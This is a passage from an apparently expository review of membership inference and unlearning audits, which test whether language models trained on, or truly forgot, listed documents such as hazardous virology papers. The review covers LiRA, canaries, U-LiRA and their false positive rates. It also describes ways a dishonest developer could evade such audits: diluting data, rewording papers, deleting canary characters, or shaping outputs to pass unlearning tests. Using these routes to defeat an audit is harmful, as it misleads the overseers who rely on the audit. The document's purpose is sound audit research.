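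### Detection and extraction

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts that LiRA ranks highest are easy to extract. They used the 1,000 top-scoring texts from the 140-million-parameter model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability q that it would produce exactly the next 50. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so reaching a 90% chance takes

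n = log(0.1) / log(1 − q)

The highest value of q for any member was about 0.0067, which means about 340 attempts to extract the text. The first version of the paper reported over 230,000 attempts for the same text. That figure corresponds to q = 10⁻⁵, whereas 0.0067 is e⁻⁵, so the error apparently came from treating a natural logarithm as base-10. The correction makes the easiest text much easier to extract than first reported but changes little for the others, because most of the 1,000 texts, members and non-members alike, had probabilities on the order of 10⁻⁴⁴ or less, too low for any realistic number of attempts to produce them.

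The two results are compatible because a detectable change in loss can still leave a text very improbable. In the worked example, training on the H5N1 paper lowered its average loss by 0.06 per token. Over 50 tokens, that multiplies the probability of the exact passage by e³, or about 20. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ would rise to only 2 × 10⁻⁴³. With enough reference models the change might be detectable, but nobody could use it to recover the text.

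This comparison shows that a flag on a virology paper is not evidence that a user could extract the paper from the model. It covers only one small model after a single pass over its data, so we can't conclude from it that extraction is hard in general.

### Planting texts a known number of times

Texts repeated on the web tend to differ from other texts in more than their number of copies. A sentence may appear often because it is short and simple, and a model might predict such a sentence well even without repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by planting randomly chosen texts in the training data.

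Wei and colleagues' eight main models have the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 models. They cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the planted texts. The planted texts include passages from books and encyclopaedia articles, biographies, chat dialogues and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. For the smaller collections, they used only some of these counts. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched a planted text, so that accidental copies would not add to the counts.

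The design works well for testing LiRA and competing methods. The texts with zero copies are non-members from the same sources as the members, and were chosen at random. The planted copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models trained on them performed no worse on general tasks.

Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Models memorised a text better when it appeared in 100 billion tokens than when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion. To study timing, they trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, and planted the texts at different stages of training. Models trained on a text only early on could forget it, which agrees with Hayes and colleagues' finding that the test has more power on texts seen late in training.

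Wei and colleagues recommend that developers dilute sensitive data in a larger corpus and place it early in training. Both practices would probably make a membership test less powerful. A developer who followed this advice to protect privacy could unintentionally make a hazardous paper harder to detect, and a dishonest one could do so on purpose.

To benefit from duplication, an auditor has to include or exclude all copies of a document together when training the reference models. If the target saw 64 copies of the H5N1 paper, the out-models must train on none of them, so the auditor would have to find every reprint and near-copy in the reference data.

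If the auditor guesses the wrong number of copies, the online test's answer can be reversed. In an invented example, the auditor's in-models saw the paper once and have a mean loss of 2.84 with a standard deviation of 0.04, while the out-models have a mean of 2.90 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The target saw 64 copies, and its loss is 2.50. The likelihood ratio is about one in a million, apparently overwhelming evidence against membership, because 2.50 is so far below both means that the wider out-model distribution has the higher density there. The offline test avoids this error because it uses only the out-model distribution.

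### Fine-tuned models of DNA

The nearest published case to hazardous biology concerns genomic language models, which predict DNA sequences much as other language models predict text. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much these models memorise during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Their paper, *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, focuses on privacy because a person cannot replace a leaked genome, a few hundred genetic variants can be enough to identify someone, and relatives share much of the same sequence.

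They chose fine-tuning because earlier work on ordinary language models had found that membership tests barely beat guessing on very large training corpora, but that models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets remained vulnerable. Their four models differ widely in size and design:

| Model | Parameters | Design | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | Small transformer built for the study | All weights |
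| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | Long-range convolutions | All weights |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | Transformer that fills in masked sections | All weights |
| Evo | 7 billion | StripedHyena, a state-space design | LoRA |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The datasets included random synthetic sequences, reference genomes of organisms with and without cell nuclei, and a benchmark covering many species. Nemecek and colleagues planted canaries, which are made-up sequences with known contents, and varied how often each was repeated. They measured memorisation in three ways: whether the model gave training sequences higher probability than comparable new ones, whether it could complete a canary, and whether a membership test could identify training sequences.

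All four models memorised some of their training data. Nemecek and colleagues report that DNA sequences, like ordinary text, are easier to extract when they are repeated more often in the training data and when the model is larger. Memorisation showed up in different measurements depending on the model's architecture, so any single measurement could understate it. The researchers therefore combine the three measurements into one score that reflects the worst result.

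This kind of score is useful to a developer who wants to catch every possible leak before release. It is less suitable for an accusation, because each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. If an auditor flagged a sequence whenever any of three tests passed its threshold, and each test had a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could be as high as 0.3%.

Viral genomes may also be harder to test than canaries. A random canary resembles nothing else in the training data, whereas a strain of H5N1 may share nearly all its sequence with hundreds of other influenza genomes. A model that was not trained on the strain could still predict most of it from those genomes. The auditor would have to detect the effect of training at the few positions where the strain differs, some of which may be the mutations that make it dangerous.

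### What this suggests for hazardous papers

No experiment described here used hazardous papers, so what follows is inference from harmless text and DNA.

The test is likely to miss a paper that appears only once in a large pretraining corpus. AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for models trained for a single pass on a normal amount of data. If the developer had used all 500 of the auditor's virology papers, and they behaved like those web texts, the bell-curve estimates imply that the test would correctly flag between one and five of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The average number correctly flagged could be several times higher if some papers are unusually easy to detect, or lower if the papers came early in training or the auditor's reference models matched the target less well than those of Hayes and colleagues did.

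Text that appears many times in the training data should be easier to detect, but the number of copies needed probably grows with the corpus. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as their own largest corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 256 copies among 500 billion tokens would be equivalent to 7,680 copies among 15 trillion. Few virology papers exist online in that many copies, although an abstract or a widely quoted sentence might recur often enough to be detected even if the rest of the paper can't be.

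Fine-tuning on the papers would probably leave the clearest signal. It comes late in training, uses a small dataset and often involves several passes, all of which tend to raise the AUC. In the closest comparison from Hayes and colleagues, the 140-million-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.944 after three passes over about 500,000 texts. An auditor should still measure power at the intended threshold, because extra passes sometimes reduced power at very low false positive rates, and later training may weaken the signal.

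All these models are far smaller than today's frontier models. The LiRA experiments stopped at about 1 billion parameters, the planted-text models at 8 billion and the genomic models at 7 billion. A larger model trained on the same data is easier to test, but frontier developers also use much more data, which reduces each paper's influence on the model. The published results don't settle which effect is stronger at that scale. It is therefore reasonable to expect low power on a paper that appears once in a frontier model's training data, but this has not been measured.

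## When the false positive rate can be trusted

A test that misses most members can still be useful if its flags are reliable. Suppose the auditor flags three of the 500 virology papers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the developer used none of the papers and the errors are independent, three or more flags would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The developer can still ask how the auditor knows that the rate is 0.1%.

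Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that nobody outside the company can answer this question for a large commercial model. They write about authors and publishers who want to prove in court that a developer used their work, but an auditor with a list of hazardous papers faces the same problem.

1. A flag is evidence of membership only if the test would rarely flag the document when the model had not trained on it. The accuser therefore has to show that the false positive rate is low.
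2. The false positive rate for a document is a probability over models trained without that document.
3. An outsider cannot produce such models, because the training data and recipe are secret and retraining costs too much.
4. A rate measured in some other way, usually by running the test on other documents, may be far from the right one.

They conclude that membership tests on ordinary documents cannot prove that a commercial model was trained on them.

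### The rate for one document

To define the null hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer has collected a dataset D containing the document x, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The false positive rate is then

FPR(x) = probability that the test flags x, given that the model was trained on D without x

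The false positive rate is a probability over the randomness of training, with the document held fixed. Many evaluators instead keep one model fixed and report the share of known non-members that the test flags.

A test's false positive rate on a particular example x can differ greatly from its rate on other non-members. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model that did not train on x has a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while its loss on every other non-member is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 wrongly flags x in half of the training runs that exclude it, but its false positive rate on the other non-members is zero, however many are tested.

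Outsiders cannot produce the right models, though this claim is the easiest to dispute because LiRA's out-models are trained without the document and so do sample from a null distribution. That distribution comes from an imitation of the developer's training process, and the auditor cannot check from outside how accurate the imitation is. As an earlier example showed, a mismatch in the training data can make the estimated false positive rate several times too low.

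Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests when researchers control the training data, or when the tests are used to narrow down candidates for a check that takes more work. An auditor who can demand the developer's records could therefore treat a flag as a reason to search them for the H5N1 paper.

### Non-members from the wrong period

To evaluate tests that need no trained reference models, researchers looked for texts that a large language model had certainly not trained on. The easiest to find were texts written after the model's training cutoff. Some of the tests got impressive results, with the best reaching an AUC of 0.839 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages.

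Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, repeated such tests with a fairer comparison. They used the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on a public collection called the Pile and held out part of it as a test set. Members and non-members therefore came from the same sources and period. The table gives AUCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. Min-k% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, zlib divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and the neighbour test subtracts the loss on slightly altered copies from the loss on the original.

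| Test | Wikipedia, same period | Wikipedia, non-members from after the cutoff | PubMed Central, same period | PubMed Central, non-members with little overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| One public reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| Min-k% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.512 | 0.792 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.506 | 0.772 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.626 | 0.497 | 0.737 |

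Every test was close to guessing on both sources when the non-members came from the same period as the members. Across all sources and model sizes, only code from GitHub gave an AUC above 0.6. Replacing the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later raised the reference test's AUC to 0.796, although the model and the members' sources had not changed. A newer reference model may have contributed, because it would predict recent articles better than Pythia does.

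Duan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much text the non-members share with the training data. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the PubMed Central non-members also appeared in the Pile. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.506 to 0.780. The increase came from the test recognising unfamiliar writing rather than non-membership itself.

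The tested passages were at most 200 words long, so these AUCs may understate what a test could do with a full paper. But using longer texts would not correct a threshold set on the wrong non-members. For example, an auditor might set a loss threshold using virology papers from after the training cutoff, which discuss strains and outbreaks that are new to the model. That threshold would be too loose for an older paper on a familiar strain, and the auditor could wrongly flag the paper as training data.

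### Tests that never query the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) exposed this problem by trying to tell members from non-members using only the text, without querying any model. If the two groups came from the same distribution, this should be no better than guessing. On eight published evaluation sets, it did better than the best reported membership test.

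| Evaluation set | Measure | Best reported test | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
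| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The methods were crude. WikiMIA's members are pages from before 2017 and its non-members are from after the start of 2023, so a rule based only on the dates mentioned in each passage found 52.3% of members. A classifier that counted words found 94.7%. For the larger arXiv set, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited only work from before 2022, which found 10.6% of members with no false positives.

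Some differences were much harder to foresee. The researchers who built the Gutenberg set had matched the books by original publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collections, with some links ending in .html instead of .htm. Using only the words of the books, Das and colleagues could still identify 16.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) also examined evaluation sets that researchers had assembled after a model was trained, and found strong differences in all of them.

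Das and colleagues show that good results on these sets are not evidence that a test detects membership. Their results do not prove that the tests detect nothing, because most of the text classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, which gave them an advantage over a test that uses only a model's scores. Together with the near-random results on Pythia, however, they suggest that the real signal was small.

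An auditor can test whether a classifier that sees only the text can separate the 500 papers from the non-members used for calibration. If it can, the measured false positive rate may not apply to the 500 papers. Failure to separate them is weaker evidence that the rate does apply, because another classifier might succeed.

Better non-members would also be difficult to find. One proposal is to compare papers from just before the cutoff with papers from just after it, but this excludes older papers. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected some sources long before that date and added others after it.

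### Near-copies and later literature

Even if the average false positive rate is correct, the rate can be much higher for documents that resemble something in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022) studied this with image classifiers in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine a trial in which an auditor gives the judge a list of images that the test flagged. The developer responds with similar images that the model certainly did not train on. If the test often flags those too, the judge dismisses the case.

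Rezaei and Liu found the lookalikes by searching a second public collection for pictures with the same label and the closest internal representation in the model. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA had a false positive rate of 0.011% on ordinary non-members and about 1.1% on the lookalikes, roughly 100 times higher. At a similarly strict threshold, it found only 0.57% of members, so it was about twice as likely to flag a lookalike of one of its most confident hits as to flag an average member. The increase was about 32-fold on another CIFAR-10 classifier and threefold on a classifier of house numbers, where the rate on ordinary non-members was already 1.3%.

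Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them was in the training data. They recommend measuring the false positive rate on the group that the flagged example belongs to, much as forensic scientists adjust DNA match probabilities for ancestry. For the H5N1 paper, this would mean calibrating on other papers about avian influenza transmission.

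Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training passages with similar ones and treated the altered passages as non-members. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the single-reference test flagged 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia passages and 4.0% of those from arXiv. This is weak evidence that near-copies are flagged less often than ordinary non-members, because the test could barely detect the original passages either. Automatic substitutions also probably make a text less fluent and so raise its loss, which doesn't happen when a virology paper is preprinted or reposted.

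Publishing a paper also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data but kept encyclopaedia pages, reviews and fan writing, the model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, although it trained on neither. Similarly, a model could learn the H5N1 paper's findings, and some of its wording, from later reviews and news reports.

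LiRA can allow for this if its out-models train on the same reviews and reports, but the auditor needs to know which of them the developer kept. Otherwise, it is safer to claim only that the model trained on the H5N1 paper *or something close to it*. That may be enough to refute a claim that the developer removed every version of the paper. If the developer promised only to remove the 500 listed documents, keeping a review that reprints the table of mutations would not break the promise, even if the table is dangerous.

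### Training on a rewritten paper

A developer could also train on a reworded version of a paper, either to hide the source or because it routinely trains on rewritten text. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) examines how well membership tests work in this case. The paper's rewording system, SAGE, leaves headings, citations and similar parts of a document unchanged and uses a language model to write three rewordings of each prose section. It then chooses the version that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original.

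They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for three passes over either the original texts or the rewritten ones, then ran nine tests on the originals. The strongest test compared the fine-tuned model's loss with that of one public reference model. The table gives this test's results for LoRA fine-tuning.

| Training text | AUC, five sources | TPR at 1% FPR, five sources | TPR at 1% FPR, PubMed |
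|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% | 19.0% |
| Rewritten | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% | 7.2% |

Rewriting therefore removed well over half of the detections on PubMed. A harsher version that also removed names, numbers and dates reduced the rate to 5.8%, but a developer who wanted a virology paper's content would be unlikely to delete its numbers. The tests worked better when Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights, with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8 even after rewriting.

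Ertan and colleagues also used other language models to grade the fine-tuned models' answers to questions about the texts. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the rewritten versions. Rewriting the texts did not seem to reduce what the models learned, but this is a weak check because training on the originals raised the score by only 1.7 points.

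When a model is trained only on the rewritten PubMed texts, the originals are non-members under the strict definition. The test flagged 7.2% of them at a threshold meant to flag 1% of non-members. An auditor might welcome those flags as evidence of near-copies in the training data, but a developer accused of training on one exact document could call them false positives.

### Withholding documents at random

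To get a valid false positive rate, a developer has to choose at random, before training, which documents the model will see. Das and colleagues recommend that researchers use models whose developers drew the training data at random from a larger pool, as with the Pile or DataComp-LM, a more recent collection of web text. If a developer filtered the data after the draw, the researcher has to apply the same filter to the non-members. Zhang and colleagues caution that a low rate on these models is little evidence of a low rate on a commercial one, so a developer under audit would have to select training data at random for its own model.

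The developer and the auditor would first agree on a pool of harmless virology papers. The developer would withhold a random half, along with any reprints and near-copies of those papers, and train on the rest. After training, the share of withheld papers that the test flags estimates its average false positive rate on that model, and the share of the other half that it flags estimates its power. As before, a claim that the false positive rate is at most 0.1% would need about 3,000 withheld papers with no flags.

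This requires the developer to agree before training, give up some useful data and let somebody verify that it withheld the chosen papers. The method also cannot include the 500 hazardous papers if the developer means to filter out all of them. The auditor then has to assume that the hazardous papers behave like the harmless ones, which may be wrong if the hazardous papers are more widely quoted.

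A publisher can use random withholding on a small scale without the developer's help. Suppose it has ten pairs of similar unpublished reports and tosses a coin to decide which report in each pair to release. If the model did not train on the released reports, and their release did not affect anything else in the training data, each has at most an even chance of having the lower loss in its pair. The chance that all ten have the lower loss is then at most 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. The coin toss is essential because it stops differences between the reports from influencing which one the publisher releases. Zhang and colleagues object to comparing a published article with its earlier drafts because the final version may be better written, and a model could give it a lower loss for that reason.

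### Ranking a planted canary

A canary makes the same idea practical for a single document. The test works like this:

1. Write down N random strings of the same form, for instance 1,000 nine-digit numbers.
2. Choose one at random and plant it in the document before the developer collects its data.
3. After training, compute the model's loss on all N strings.
4. Rank them from lowest loss to highest, and flag the document if the planted string is among the first k.

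Zhang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is at most k/N when the planted string is chosen at random from N candidates and the test counts a positive if that string ranks in the top k. If the choice of string did not influence the model, the planted string is equally likely to be any of the N, and at most k of them can rank in the top k. With 1,000 strings, the planted string has at most a 0.1% probability of ranking first by chance.

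The bound holds whatever the model's architecture or training data, and it needs no reference models. An unusual model might score one string far above the others without having trained on it, but the random choice is unlikely to have picked that string. The auditor can also combine several canaries. If the auditor draws them independently and the model has not trained on them, their ranks are independent, which avoids the shared errors that undermine pooled tests on ordinary papers. With 20 such canaries, the chance that eight or more rank in the top tenth is at most about 0.04%.

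The proof requires that the string be chosen at random and that the choice affect the model only through the document. A string hidden in a web page's code will probably meet the second condition, since few people would read or repeat it. The auditor should also deposit the list and the choice with a third party beforehand, because an accuser who chose the string after seeing the ranking could always pick the top-ranked one.

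A valid false positive rate does not guarantee that the test will detect anything. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed canaries that are easier to detect in fine-tuned language models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they report a true positive rate of 49.6% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for earlier canaries. They did not need to train reference models.

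Repeating a canary also makes it easier to extract, as it does with ordinary text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how often canaries could be extracted from a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The rate was 0.3% for canaries inserted once, 69% for those inserted 10 times and 94% for those inserted 50 times.

Other researchers have tried to hide the marks in real documents. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes pairs of marks made from invisible characters. The auditor prompts the model with the first mark of a pair, checks whether it produces the second, and ranks the result against marks that were never used. Again after fine-tuning, the method detected 96.7% of marked texts with no false positives. A developer could defeat it by deleting invisible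 characters, as many would during routine cleaning. *Protecting Copyrighted Material with Unique Identifiers in Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that identifiers following any single pattern could be removed in the same way, and suggests using several kinds.

Some documents already contain strings that can act much like canaries. Rossi et al. (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use cryptographic hashes and shortened web links, for which an auditor can generate any number of equally likely alternatives after training. This could help with older documents, but few virology papers are likely to contain such strings. A gene sequence's catalogue number would not work, because databases do not assign these numbers at random.

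### Canaries in hazardous papers

The auditor needs less from the developer when someone else plants the canaries. If a journal hides one in each new hazardous paper, the developer only has to provide the model's probabilities for the candidate strings, and with open weights the auditor can compute them without the developer's help. If the developer plants the canaries, the auditor also has to trust that the developer put them in the training data as agreed and treated them like other text.

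A canary inside a hazardous paper can test a filter directly. If the filter removes the paper, it also removes the canary, so a high rank for the canary is good evidence that a marked copy got through. The auditor must make sure the string appears nowhere else, including on the paper's abstract page, which a filter might reasonably keep. The method comes too late for the H5N1 paper if unmarked copies are already widespread on the web.

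Canaries planted in harmless text measure only how well the model memorises canaries. The result also depends heavily on the choice of string, since Panda and colleagues' canaries and the earlier ones differed nearly twelvefold on the same model. Virology papers and viral genomes have many near relatives in the training data, while random numbers do not. A model could therefore memorise every canary even if training on the H5N1 paper barely changed its loss on that paper. It could also fail to memorise a canary it saw once but learn the paper's findings from a dozen other papers that report them.

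## Adapting the test to models that have unlearned

A developer might admit that it trained on the 500 virology papers but say that it has since unlearned them. LiRA is not suited to testing this claim, because a model that trained on the H5N1 paper and then unlearned it may resemble neither the in-models nor the out-models.

In the worked example, the mean loss on the H5N1 paper was 2.84 for in-models and 2.90 for out-models, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. Suppose the developer's unlearning procedure tends to raise the loss on the forget set too far, so that models that have unlearned the paper have a mean loss of 3.00, with the same standard deviation. If the target's loss is also 3.00, that loss is about 7.4 times as likely from a model that unlearned the paper as from one that never trained on it. But LiRA compares only in-models with out-models, so it gives a likelihood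 ratio of 0.04, which looks like strong evidence that the developer never used the paper.

### The unlearning game

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapt the membership game to this situation.

1. The challenger draws a training set and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger picks a forget set from the training examples and runs the unlearning procedure on the model.
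3. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example from the forget set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh example that was never in the training set.
4. The tester receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses heads or tails. The tester knows the population of examples, the training procedure and the unlearning procedure.

The developer has already admitted to training on the listed papers, so the auditor learns nothing new from a correct guess about one of them. The useful result is the tester's accuracy over many examples, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

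A membership test's poor performance is evidence of good unlearning only if the test is strong. Hayes and colleagues argue that most earlier evaluations used weak tests, which applied the same rule to every example. These population tests might use a single loss threshold, or a small classifier trained on the losses of some forgotten and unseen examples. They have the same weakness as the plain loss threshold in ordinary membership testing.

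The tester can also win by noticing that the loss on a forgotten example is too high. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the developer's goal. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between removing a bias, which calls for as many errors as possible on the forget set, and protecting privacy, which calls for an error no higher than a retrained model's. A developer who wants its model to be useless for virology may be aiming for the highest possible loss on the H5N1 paper. The tester could then easily recognise the paper as unlearned, and the developer might not mind. The developer has failed by its own standard only if it claimed that the model matches a retrained one.

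### Training, unlearning and retraining

Kurmanji and colleagues published what they believe to be the first adaptation of LiRA to unlearning, which they call LiRA-for-unlearning. Hayes and colleagues call their version U-LiRA. For a single document, it works like this:

1. Draw a training set that includes the document, and train a model on it.
2. Run the developer's unlearning procedure on that model to remove the document, and record the unlearned model's score on it.
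3. Train another model from scratch on the same set without the document, and record its score.
4. Repeat until there are enough scores of both kinds.
5. Fit one bell curve to the scores from unlearned models, with mean μ_u and variance σ_u², and another to the scores from retrained models, with mean μ_r and variance σ_r².
6. Compute the target's score s on the document, and compare the heights of the two curves at s.

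The result is a probability:

P(unlearned) = N(s; μ_u, σ_u²) / [ N(s; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(s; μ_r, σ_r²) ]

Here N(s; μ, σ²) is the height at s of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The formula treats the two possibilities as equally likely beforehand. U-LiRA predicts "unlearned" when the probability is above one half, that is, when the likelihood ratio is above 1. To measure power at a low false positive rate, an auditor would need a much stricter threshold.

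The test uses both curves in full, so an unlearning procedure has to match the spread of the losses as well as their mean. If a procedure stops as soon as the loss on the H5N1 paper reaches 2.90, for example, the unlearned models might have the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01. A loss of exactly 2.90 would then be five times as likely from an unlearned model as from a retrained one, because the losses of retrained models vary more.

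A document can also be in a third state, in which the developer trained on it and never tried to unlearn it. This might happen to a virology paper if the forget set left out a second copy in an odd format. Hayes and colleagues add a third bell curve, fitted to scores from models that still have the example in their retain set, and choose the state whose curve is highest at s. The table applies this to the invented losses above, treating the three states as equally likely beforehand.

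| State of the H5N1 paper | Mean loss | Probability if the target's loss is 3.00 | Probability if it is 2.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 2.90 | 12% | 33% |
| Trained on, then unlearned | 3.00 | 88% | 0.4% |
| Trained on and retained | 2.84 | 0.5% | 67% |

In their experiments on photographs, adding the third state did not make the test less accurate. Retained images were easy to identify after unlearning, and most errors came from confusing forgotten and unseen images.

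### The first version

Kurmanji and colleagues developed their test alongside SCRUB, an unlearning method. SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set, which push the model's predictions away from the original model's, and passes over the retain set, which keep them close to the original's. This can leave the error on the forget set suspiciously high. In an optional final step, called rewinding, the developer measures the finished model's error on similar images it never trained on, then returns to the saved checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

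Rewinding can greatly change a test's results. In one experiment, researchers removed 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class from a classifier and used a simple population test to distinguish them from unseen images.

| Model | Accuracy of the population test |
|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 65.3% |
| After SCRUB | 78.0% |
| After SCRUB with rewinding | 58.7% |
| Retrained without the images | 54.0% |

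SCRUB without rewinding made the forgotten images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning.

For the likelihood-ratio test, Kurmanji and colleagues trained 256 reference models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on forget sets of 200 images from one class. They describe 10,000 unlearning runs for each of the 256 models, which would be 2.56 million per method. The real total may have been about 10,000, since Hayes and colleagues later ran unlearning 40 times on each of 256 models. Rankings were similar across the five target models used for each method. SCRUB, with runs filtered to imitate rewinding, was the hardest method to detect, especially at low false positive rates. A method that only fine-tuned the last part of the network on the retain set was mostly no better than the original model.

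### U-LiRA on photographs

Hayes and colleagues focused their paper on comparing population tests with per-example tests. They trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random 25,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each classifier, they drew 40 random forget sets, each with 200 images of the same class, and unlearned each set separately. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. They used 5,120 of these as reference models and the rest as targets.

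The class has 5,000 training images. For each, the researchers could find 128 reference models that had unlearned the image, 128 that had retained it and 128 that had never trained on it. They discarded unlearning runs that failed the method's own criteria for success, so the results describe runs a developer would have considered satisfactory.

The population test used was a classifier trained on the target's own outputs for half of the forgotten images and an equal number of unseen ones. It was the strongest of the population tests tried. Training on the target's outputs also gave it an advantage over U-LiRA, which had to learn from other models.

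Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB, or with a method called SPARSITY that fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%. A developer who used only this test could reasonably conclude that the model retained little information about the forgotten images. For the same methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population test's. If the population test's advantage was just under 5 percentage points, U-LiRA's accuracy was about 60% to 65%.

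The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order, so a test that needs little compute may be enough to choose between methods. It is much less suitable for deciding whether the chosen method works well enough.

These figures are accuracies, so they don't show how many forgotten images U-LiRA would find at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifiers also overfitted more than a well-trained model would. Their test accuracy was about 73%, partly because the researchers followed earlier unlearning work in leaving out data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). But removing part of a single class was the hardest setting for the tester in the earlier work by Kurmanji and colleagues, so the choice of forget set did not favour U-LiRA.

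### Images that became easier to detect

Averages over the forget set can hide individual examples that unlearning makes easier to detect. For each of the 5,000 images, Hayes and colleagues took 100 target models that had the image in their forget set and compared U-LiRA's average membership probability before and after unlearning. SCRUB and SPARSITY lowered the probability for a large share of images, but every method raised it for some, so a person who asked for deletion could end up more exposed than before.

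Unlearning also made some retained images easier to identify as training data. This happened to nearly 70% of the retained images of that class with NegGrad+, which trains on the retain set while raising the loss on the forget set, and to over half with SCRUB and SPARSITY. The likely reason is that all three methods train further on the retain set, which can increase memorisation of it.

For hazardous data, this side effect could help an auditor. If the developer unlearned 490 virology papers and overlooked ten, the extra training might make those ten easier to find, provided it included them. Many methods train on only a small sample of the retain set, which would probably not contain the overlooked papers.

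Results for the same image varied between models even when the only difference was the order of the training data. In one case, the forgotten and unseen bell curves were well separated, and the average membership probability over 100 models that had forgotten the image was above 0.9. But the probability was below 0.6 for 20 of those models, and for ten of them U-LiRA wrongly concluded that the model had never trained on the image. An auditor with a single unlearned model therefore can't conclude much from a reassuring result on one paper.

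Bell curves can also describe the scores poorly after unlearning. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the scores of unlearned models had two peaks but nearly the same mean and variance as those of models that had never seen the example. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, and its accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers replaced the bell curves with a more flexible estimate of each distribution. For one real CIFAR-10 image with a skewed distribution, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. Hayes and colleagues note that somebody could give a model two-peaked outputs without retraining it, so a developer could do this deliberately to pass the test.

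### U-LiRA on a language model

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2 S, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of 1,000 prompts with good answers, together with 300 examples of their own:

- 100 random strings of letters and digits;
- 100 questions and answers that contained private information;
- 100 ordinary questions with false or misleading answers.

After 15 passes, the model could reproduce the expected answers to all 300 examples. The researchers then made it unlearn one group of 100 at a time, either by raising the loss on that group or by training further on the rest. They repeated the fine-tuning 20 times with the 300 examples and 20 times without them, and used half of the models as references, so each bell curve was fitted to only ten scores.

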